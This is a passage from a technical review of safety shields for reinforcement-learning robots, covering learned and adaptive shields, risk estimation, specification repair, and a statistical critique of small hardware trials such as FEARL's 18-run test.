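Waga and colleagues' program stores every sequence of actions and outcomes as a branch of a tree. It then merges points in the tree that seem to be the same state, using a variant of RPNI, an algorithm for learning automata from examples. At regular intervals, it solves the safety game on the learned automaton and replaces the shield.

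Merging lets the shield block an action that the robot has never tried in a given situation if that action led to a violation in a similar one. The original RPNI algorithm merges two points unless the data show that they differ. Early in training there is little data, so RPNI would merge points that do differ, and the shield would block harmless actions. Waga and colleagues therefore merge two points only if the records contain a long enough sequence of events that followed both.

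An untried action counts as safe, because otherwise the robot could never explore. In the corridor, the robot therefore has to crash from (5, 2) twice, once by braking and once by holding its speed, to find out that (5, 2) is lost. The backward computation forbids accelerating in (3, 1) only after both crashes.

This shield reduced the number of training episodes with violations in all seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per method. The reduction was about 77% in a car-racing game but only about 20%, from 6,996 to 5,623, in a grid world with a second, randomly moving robot. In tests of the finished controllers, the shield raised the share of safe episodes from 57% to 100% in a taxi game. In the grid world, it lowered that share from 80% to 73% and the average reward from 0.37 to 0.07. Waga and colleagues suspect that the merging had blocked useful exploration there.

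Repeated merging slows training. Training took 76 minutes instead of 3 in the grid world, and 209 minutes instead of 128 in the racing game, where the simulation itself was slow.

The method guarantees safety only in the limit, and only if the robot eventually tries every action the shield allows and its episodes are long enough to reach every state. The system must also be deterministic once the environment's action is known, so the guarantee doesn't cover a floor where the wheels slip at random unless a sensor reports each slip.

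### Estimating probabilities and risks

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate their ranges of transition probabilities from simulator samples before training starts. This takes many samples because all the ranges must be correct at once. Suppose a model has 1,000 transitions and the engineers want 95% confidence overall. If the robot never slips in 100 trials of an action, the method they use still allows a slip probability of up to 10%. After 1,000 trials without a slip, the upper limit is about 1%, and after 20,000, the largest number they used, it is about 0.05%.

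Trials alone cannot rule out a slip, so the program also needs either a list of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities. The 95% confidence applies to the simulator that supplied the samples, not to a physical robot.

RECREG can learn during the task. It trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations. The shield allows an action if the risk of a violation is below the limit for that step, assuming the backup policy takes over immediately afterwards. As the backup policy improves, it can rescue the robot from more situations, so the shield allows more actions.

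Goodall and Belardinelli describe three ways to compute this risk. If the transition probabilities are known, the program calculates it exactly and the limit holds from the first episode. If they are unknown, the program can estimate them by counting how often each transition occurs. The limit then holds with high confidence once the robot has tried every action in every state often enough, and the number of trials required is proportional to

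(H/ε)² · |S| · log(|A| · |S| / δ),

where H is the number of steps within which an unsafe action reveals itself, ε the permitted error in the risk, |S| and |A| the numbers of states and actions, and δ the permitted chance that the guarantee fails. For a small problem with 100 states, 3 actions, H = 10 and ε = δ = 0.01, this is about a billion trials of each action in each state, leaving aside a constant factor. A robot that makes ten decisions a second would need more than three years for a single action in a single state. The formula describes the worst case, but it shows that the proof offers little protection during ordinary training.

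The third option is a safety critic, a table or neural network that learns the risk directly from experience. Its guarantee holds only once learning has converged. In both modes without known probabilities, the shield may let unsafe actions through early in learning.

In tests on grid worlds, Pac-Man and similar tasks, the RECREG agents reached the required safety level in almost all cases, with exceptions mainly in the larger models. These figures cover only the last 100 episodes of training, so they leave out violations at the start. When the probabilities were known, RECREG also earned more reward in four tasks than the earlier shield, in which the agent divides a risk budget among the next states. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to RECREG's simpler choice of actions.

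A version with neural networks learned to play the video game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must surface for oxygen. It earned more reward than the other safe-learning methods and had a low violation rate, but its safety argument depends on the network having learned an accurate model of the game.

*PROSH* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2025) also uses a learned critic, but limits the expected total cost instead of the probability of a violation. The paper proves a bound on this cost that applies throughout training, but the bound depends on the critic's error, which can be large at first and is hard to measure without the true values.

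### Loosening the shield by proof

Feng and colleagues avoid most violations during learning by starting with a cautious shield and loosening it only when measurements justify doing so. An engineer writes a model with unknown quantities and uses a proof assistant to prove that the shield is safe for any values of those quantities within given bounds. While the robot runs, a program narrows the bounds. It does not have to solve a new safety game, because the proof already covers every value of the bounds.

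One of their examples is a train that must stop before a certain point. The train moves at speed v and chooses an acceleration u, but an unknown disturbance adds up to φ to it. If the train can brake at rate B and makes a decision every T seconds, the shield allows u only if the distance to the stopping point is at least

vT + (u + φ)T²/2 + (v + (u + φ)T)² / (2(B − φ)).

The first two terms are the distance covered before the next decision, and the last is the braking distance after it. (The full model also allows for an unknown factor that multiplies u.) For example, suppose a train is travelling at 20 metres per second, with T = 1 second, u = 0.5 and B = 1 metre per second squared. If the engineers know only that the disturbance is at most 0.3, the train must have at least 329 metres available to be allowed to accelerate. If measurements lower the bound to 0.1, it needs 256 metres.

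The measurements are noisy, so each new bound has a small chance of being wrong. The program adds a margin of σz/√n to the average of n measurements, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise and z depends on the permitted chance of error. For a permitted chance of 10⁻⁸, z is about 5.6. With σ = 0.1, a single measurement needs a margin of 0.56, which makes it useless when the old bound is 0.3. The average of 100 measurements needs a margin of only 0.056, so an average of 0.044 would lower the bound to 0.1.

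Each attempt uses up part of a safety budget, whether or not it produces a better bound. In most of the experiments, the budget was a failure probability of 10⁻⁷ per episode, enough for ten attempts. Once the budget is used up, the bounds stay as they are and the robot remains safe under the last shield. A learned policy decides when to use the budget and which measurements to combine, but it may not see the measured values beforehand, because it could then discard unfavourable measurements and keep the favourable ones. For the same reason, the program never reuses a measurement at a later step.

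Better bounds can only enlarge the set of safe states, so the handover problem does not arise. Feng and colleagues require a proof of this property for every shield.

They compared their shield with one whose bounds stayed fixed. Neither had a crash in training or testing. The table shows the average reward after training, with the unshielded agents' training crashes in brackets:

| Task | No shield | Adaptive shield | Fixed cautious shield |
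|---|---|---|---|
| Train on one hilly track | 8.3 (111) | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Train on varying tracks, irregular slopes | 10.0 (103) | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Train on varying tracks, noisy sensors | 9.5 (94) | 9.1 | 5.8 |
| Robot looking for a bridge at night | 3.9 (326) | 4.2 | −5.0 |
| Aircraft avoiding an intruder | 6.7 (987) | 6.6 | 4.5 |

Shielding added at most 15% to the computing time during training.

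The aircraft task is relevant to the dispute over whether a shield should assume worst-case or lawful drivers, because its shield can change its assumption during an encounter. The shield first treats the other aircraft as an adversary, which is the worst case, but allows gentler manoeuvres if observations show that the aircraft is following the collision-avoidance rules.

All these results come from simulators that satisfied the model's assumptions, such as a known level of sensor noise and a known limit on how quickly the slope of a track can change. The 10⁻⁷ budget accounts for unlucky measurements but not for errors in these assumptions. Writing a suitable model and proving it safe also takes expert work for each new kind of robot.

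### Repairing a false assumption

A monitor can detect when the robot's surroundings violate the model, but an engineer still has to decide what to do next. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) automates this step for models written as logical assumptions. When an assumption fails, the program pauses the agent, weakens the assumption to fit what happened, and computes a new shield. If no shield can enforce the original rules under the weaker assumption, the program weakens the rules too.

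In one test, a pump had to run when the water in a mine was high and stay off when there was methane. The original model assumed that high water and methane never occur together. When they did, the repaired rule required pumping only when there was no methane. The repaired shield enforced this rule and the methane rule in every test episode, while an unchanged shield failed in all of them. In Seaquest, the submarine's oxygen began to run out twice as fast as assumed. Agents always ran out of oxygen with the unchanged shield but never with the repaired one.

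The success rate in the mine measures how often the weakened rule was met, so the mine could still flood. Choosing to risk a flood instead of an explosion was also a judgement about which danger is worse, and data from the pump cannot settle it. Pausing to find a new rule is harmless in a simulator, but a real submarine keeps using oxygen during the search.

### Convergence and the cost of loosening

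Tabular Q-learning has been proven to converge under a shield only when the shield responds to each request by a fixed rule. If the shield changes during training, a request to accelerate may make the robot brake at first and accelerate later, and the learner's value estimate for that request mixes the two outcomes.

Robust shields avoid this problem if engineers finish them before training begins. Feng and colleagues restore a fixed decision process by adding the bounds, the remaining budget and a record of the available measurements to the state. A change in the shield is then an ordinary transition to another state, but the learning problem becomes much larger.

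Goodall and Belardinelli let the shield change as long as it eventually stops changing. They prove that the task policy's value estimates converge to the optimal values under the final shield. Whenever the shield blocks an action, the program moves that action's estimate towards zero, which is the lowest possible value because rewards in this setting are never negative. This stops the learner from repeatedly choosing blocked actions. But if the shield later allows the action, its estimate is still close to zero, so the learner will try it only while exploring. A learner that has almost stopped exploring may therefore gain little from a less restrictive shield.

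Repeated loosening also weakens a statistical guarantee unless the program tracks the total risk. If engineers rebuilt a robust shield ten times with new data, each time with 95% confidence, the chance that at least one of the ten was unsafe could be as high as 50%. They could keep 95% confidence overall by building each shield with 99.5% confidence, which requires more samples. The safety budget of Feng and colleagues serves the same purpose.

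A cautious shield can also prevent the robot from collecting the data that would justify loosening it. In the bridge task, the robot could get the missing information from a safe place. It learned to approach the river, switch on its lamp and follow the bank until it found the bridge, whereas under the fixed shield it never learned to cross. Tyre grip at high speed is harder to measure because the robot has to drive fast, which a shield that assumes poor grip will not allow.

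## What the hardware demonstrations establish

Most of the shields described so far have run only in simulators, and the rest have run on physical robots in small trials. What such a trial establishes depends on how realistic it was, how many runs it included, and whether the robot also made comparable runs without its shield.

### Four degrees of realism

Tests of shields can be sorted by how freely the world can depart from the shield's model:

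- In a matched simulation, the simulated robot follows the same assumptions as the shield. The deadline filter of Yüksel and colleagues is an example, since their simulated robot moves exactly as the filter's formula assumes and disturbances never exceed the known limit. Such a test can find programming errors and measure the effect on learning, but it cannot reveal that the model is wrong.
- In an independent simulation, a separate physics engine or recorded data determines what happens, and the shield's model only approximates it.
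- In a hardware deployment, a physical robot runs a policy that learned in simulation, with the shield on.
- In hardware learning, the policy learns on the physical robot while the shield protects it.

Simulated tests can deliberately differ from the training conditions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) trains a simulated four-legged robot and then tests it on uneven ground, with noisy sensors and commands, and under external pushes. Such tests reveal only the weaknesses that the researchers thought to simulate, whereas tests on a physical floor can also reveal ones they did not anticipate.

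Learning on hardware is a harder test of a shield than deployment because an untrained policy frequently selects dangerous actions, while a well-trained one may select so few that the shield rarely intervenes.

But a more realistic test is not always stronger evidence. Lee flew 180 simulated missions with and without a filter, which says more about that filter than a single video of a physical robot would. The table therefore lists the number of trials and the comparison separately:

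| Study | Realism | What limits the actions | Trials with the shield | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouton and colleagues, left turn | Matched simulation | Probabilistic shield | 10,000 per setting | Learner without shield |
| Lee, quadrotor | Independent simulation | Hand-written filter | 180 | Same missions without filter |
| Manganaris and colleagues, robot arm | Hardware deployment | Learned safety function | No count | None |
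| *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, legged robot | Hardware deployment | Learned critic and backup policy | 30 | Statistical lower bound |
| Lin and colleagues, legged robot | Hardware deployment | Learned reachability filter | 100 | 100 runs without filter |
| FEARL, wheeled robot | Hardware deployment | Rules about the current laser scan | 18 | Same policy without shield |
| Evans and colleagues, scale-model car | Hardware learning | Precomputed grid of safe states | 1 training run | Simulation-trained policy |
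| Mao and colleagues, legged robot | Hardware learning | Model-based backup controller | 20 episodes | Simulation-trained policies |

None of these physical robots used a classic automaton-based shield, and neither did the physical arms described earlier.

*Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (Manganaris, Giammarino and Qureshi, 2025) uses a temporal-logic automaton to track the stage of the task and the safety condition for that stage. However, a neural network learns which actions are safe, so there is no verified component. The policy completed all 16 simulated runs and then moved a physical arm around a storage cabinet. The researchers had aligned the simulated cabinet exactly with the real one, and the policy chose its actions from the state of the simulation. The physical run therefore shows mainly that the arm can carry out the planned movements.

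### Two robots that learned under protection

Of the systems in the table, the supervisor in *Bypassing the Simulation-to-reality Gap* (Evans, Betz and colleagues, 2022) is the most similar to a classic shield. Evans, Betz and colleagues built it for a one-tenth-scale racing car. They divided the track into 2.5-centimetre cells and the car's heading into 41 directions. Working backwards from the track's edges, a program then removed every state from which all nine steering angles led off the track or into a state it had already removed. This is similar to computing a winning region, but without an environment player. The model assumes that the car moves exactly as the equations predict, with no sideways slip.

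The policy started with random weights and learned on the car itself, at a constant 2 metres per second and ten decisions a second. Whenever the policy chose an unsafe steering angle, the supervisor steered towards the centre line instead and gave a penalty of 1 point, which was the only reward signal. At first the policy rarely chose a safe angle, but between steps 300 and 400 it began to need noticeably less correction. The car never crashed, and training finished after about 800 steps, or two laps, which took about ten minutes including pauses for computation.

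This is good evidence that a simple precomputed shield can protect a real car from a very bad driving policy. But the evidence comes from one training run on one track at one speed, and nobody trained the car without the supervisor. Evans and colleagues instead removed the supervisor after training and compared the finished policy to one trained in simulation. The policy trained on the real car was faster on the training track (32.5 seconds a lap against 35.5) and on a second track (10.1 against 12.8). The two policies also learned from different rewards, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the supervisor.

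*Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) lets a four-legged robot continue learning on hardware after training in simulation. A backup controller takes over when the robot reaches the edge of an inner region, well before the actual safety limit. The gap allows for delays in sensing, computation and the motors. The proof that the backup brings the robot back assumes a limit on the error of its physical model.

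Mao and colleagues took the unusual step of challenging the assumption that model error stays within a set limit. They tested three combinations of kicks and pushes, loads of about 4 pounds dropped on the robot's back, and disturbances added to its commands. A program also estimates the model error as the robot walks and computes a compensating action if the error exceeds the limit. They report that the robot stayed safe throughout, while policies trained with an earlier method did not. They support this with videos and plots rather than counts of violations. Training lasted only 20 episodes of 15 seconds, or five minutes of walking.

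### The FEARL trial

*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) reports a June 2026 trial that compared the same policy on a physical robot with and without its shield. The robot was meant to follow instructions in ordinary language. Such robots rely on foundation models, large neural networks pretrained on broad collections of data, which are far too big for existing verification tools.

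The FEARL system splits the policy into a controller and a small network. The controller contains the foundation model and condenses the task into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. The small network, which has two layers of 32 units, combines this list with readings from safety sensors and picks the action. Only the small network has to pass verification. The verification covers every list the controller could produce, so it still applies when the foundation model misinterprets an instruction.

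The physical robot was a Hello Robot Stretch 2, a wheeled robot with an arm. It had to drive to one of three areas marked on the floor of a space about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. In simulation, it could turn left, turn right or drive forward. Five safety rules used 11 laser distance readings from across the half-circle in front of the robot and forbade movement towards anything within 20 centimetres. For example, if the three leftmost distances were below 20 centimetres, the robot could neither turn left nor drive forward.

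The shield follows the group's earlier method of checking actions only where the policy might make a mistake. Before deployment, a program certified 77.1% of the small network's input space, and the shield is active only in the rest.

The results over 18 shielded episodes were as follows:

| | Shield on | Shield off |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 61.1% | 61.1% |
| Collided | 0% | 27.8% |

The shield intervened in 7.8% of steps on the physical robot. In simulated versions of the task where the robot also had an overhead image, the shield replaced only 0.12% or 1.13% of actions, and the unshielded policies collided in 1.3% or 2.7% of episodes. The physical robot's policy lacked this image, which may explain part of the difference in intervention rates.

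The unchanged success rate suggests that the shield mostly turned collisions into other failures, such as running out of time. In one incident, the tracking system reported a wrong position, so the robot had the wrong location for its goal. It still avoided obstacles because the shield used only the laser.

Corsi and colleagues describe the 7.8% as consistent with the 22.9% of the input space that they could not certify. This is a weak check, because the 22.9% is a share of all possible inputs, and a robot in a small arena encounters some inputs far more often than others.

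The rules tested in the trial differ from a classic temporal-logic shield because they use only the current scan and are not derived by solving a game. They can also leave the robot without an allowed action. When there are obstacles within 20 centimetres on both the left and the right, the rules together forbid turning left, turning right and driving forward. They would therefore fail the offline check by Kim and colleagues, which requires a safe action for every combination of readings.

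### How much 18 clean runs can show

Suppose each run ends in a collision with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability of 18 clean runs is then (1 − p)¹⁸. This equals 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/18) ≈ 15.3%.

At the 95% confidence level (one-sided), 18 clean runs therefore rule out only collision rates above about 15%. A robot that hits something in every eighth run would still have a 9% chance of passing such a trial. The limit falls slowly as the number of runs grows:

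| Runs without a collision | Upper limit on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 18 | 15.3% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

A single collision raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 299 runs to 473. Larger trials with a few failures can still be more informative than small clean ones. Lin and colleagues' filtered robot collided once in 50 runs on a normal floor, which gives an upper limit of 9.1%, lower than the limit from FEARL's clean record. (Their 50 runs used five different controllers, so this is the limit for an average over the five.)

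Simulated FEARL episodes last at most 125 seconds. At that length, 299 runs would be tedious but possible, taking a little over ten hours of driving plus the time to reset the robot. Showing that the collision rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a collision, or more than 14 months of uninterrupted driving.

Comparing the two arms is a separate calculation. Corsi and colleagues give the number of runs only for the shielded policy, but 18 is also the smallest number that could produce both unshielded percentages, with 11 successes and 5 collisions. If both arms had 18 runs and the shield made no difference, the five collisions would be spread at random over 36 runs. The probability that all five would land in the unshielded arm is

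(18/36) · (17/35) · (16/34) · (15/33) · (14/32) ≈ 2.3%.

Counting the opposite result, with all five collisions in the shielded arm, doubles this to a two-sided p-value of 0.045, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. With four unshielded collisions instead of five, it would be 0.10, and with five unshielded collisions and one shielded, it would be 0.18. Even if the true collision rates were exactly 27.8% and zero, a repeat of the same size would give a p-value below 0.05 only about 59% of the time.

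The equal success rates are even weaker evidence. With 18 runs per condition, the true rates could differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction. A trial of this size would probably miss a loss like the one in simulation, where the shield lowered the success rate of one FEARL version from 80.1% to 68.2%.

These calculations also treat the runs as independent samples of the conditions that matter. All of FEARL's runs took place in one small arena with one trained policy, so even 299 clean runs there would be little evidence of how the robot would behave in a kitchen with a glass door. Likewise, the scale-model car's 800 decision steps came from one policy on one track, so they are not 800 independent trials.

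### Proof instead of counting

A defender of shields can reply that the case for them rests on proof, not on counting clean runs. Corsi and colleagues make this argument, writing that systems that must almost never fail would need an infeasible amount of testing, and that failures may still appear outside the tested conditions. A proof covers every case in the model, including combinations of events that no trial would produce.

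Könighofer and colleagues stress that a shield's guarantee is relative to its model. A trial on a physical robot is therefore most useful for testing the proof's premises, such as that the model is complete and the sensors are accurate. Running a few dozen trials only to confirm the proof's conclusion adds little.

FEARL's proof leaves more to test in a trial than a classic shield's would. The shield does not check actions in the certified volume, and the guarantee there is statistical. With 97.6% confidence, at most 0.5% of that volume contains inputs for which the network breaks a rule. The proof also concerns rules about laser distances, so a further argument is needed to show that a robot that obeys them does not collide.

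Several details could break that link. At a distance of 20 centimetres, neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart, enough for a table leg to fit between them. Taken literally, each rule applies only when all of its rays are short, so an obstacle that only one ray hits would not trigger it. To reduce noise, the program averages each distance over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans a second. With five scans, the average lags by 0.2 seconds. At its top speed of 0.25 metres per second, the simulated robot would then be 5 centimetres closer to an obstacle ahead than the reading shows, a quarter of the threshold. When the laser gets no valid return, the program records the maximum distance of 3 metres, so it treats a surface that reflects no light back as open space.

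None of this caused a collision in eighteen runs in the arena. A direct test would place thin, dark and transparent objects in the robot's path and compare the processed distances with the true ones.

A shield's assumptions are often easier to refute than its safety record. In the corridor example, a robot that slides one cell too far in the middle of the corridor hits nothing, so the run would count as a success if only collisions were counted. But the slide disproves an abstraction that assumes the robot never slides. Logging every step would reveal this error long before it happened next to the wall.

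In Lee's quadrotor study, an earlier part of the software, separate from the filter, was supposed to guarantee that the aircraft could stop within the free space its camera had measured. Lee measured the simulated aircraft's delayed response to commands and concluded, without needing crash statistics, that the guarantee did not apply. In Lee's logs, the learned policies headed outside the camera's view or towards a point without valid depth data in 26% to 36% of their decisions, compared with 3.7% for the planner they had imitated.

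Logging every step does not give a small trial the statistical strength of a large one, though. Suppose the robot makes 18 runs of 100 steps and every measured state lies within the model's predictions. Even if the steps were independent, this would only bound the rate of unpredicted steps at about 0.17%. At that rate, a 100-step run would still have a 15% chance of containing at least one, the same figure as before. The logs are valuable because most unpredicted steps do no harm, so recording one can reveal a false premise without an accident.

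### What a convincing trial would log

A clean run is informative only if something could have gone wrong. At least 13 of FEARL's 18 unshielded runs would also have counted as clean, and the Crazyflies completed 17 of 18 flights without contact although no filter was running. A trial therefore has to record how often the shield was needed, along with whether the premises of its proof were true. For each decision step, the log would contain:

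- the sensor readings, the shield's estimate of the state, and an independent measurement of the robot's true position and of any contact
- the action the policy requested, the action the robot executed, and the reason for any difference
- the time from the sensor reading to the motor command
- the set of next states the model predicted, and the next state the robot actually reached
- the distance to the nearest obstacle, so that near misses appear as well as collisions

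A hardware trial should run the same policy from the same starting positions with the shield on and off, in random order, so that a draining battery or a worn tyre affects both conditions equally. Where unshielded runs would be too dangerous, researchers can use soft obstacles or lower speeds. A third condition with a crude safety mechanism, such as stopping whenever anything is within 20 centimetres, would show whether the verified shield is better than a much simpler one. Researchers should also deliberately strain the shield's assumptions in some runs, as Mao and colleagues did with kicks and dropped loads, and report how many times the robot broke the safety rule.

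Researchers should also fix the number of runs and the definition of a collision beforehand, and report aborted runs. Lee's study comes closest to this standard, although it took place in a simulator. Lee published the test protocol before running the experiments and listed later deviations from it. The success rate with the filter was 52.2% (95% confidence interval 45.0% to 59.4%), and a paired test of the improvement gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁰. Lee also released the records of every mission so that others can check the counts.
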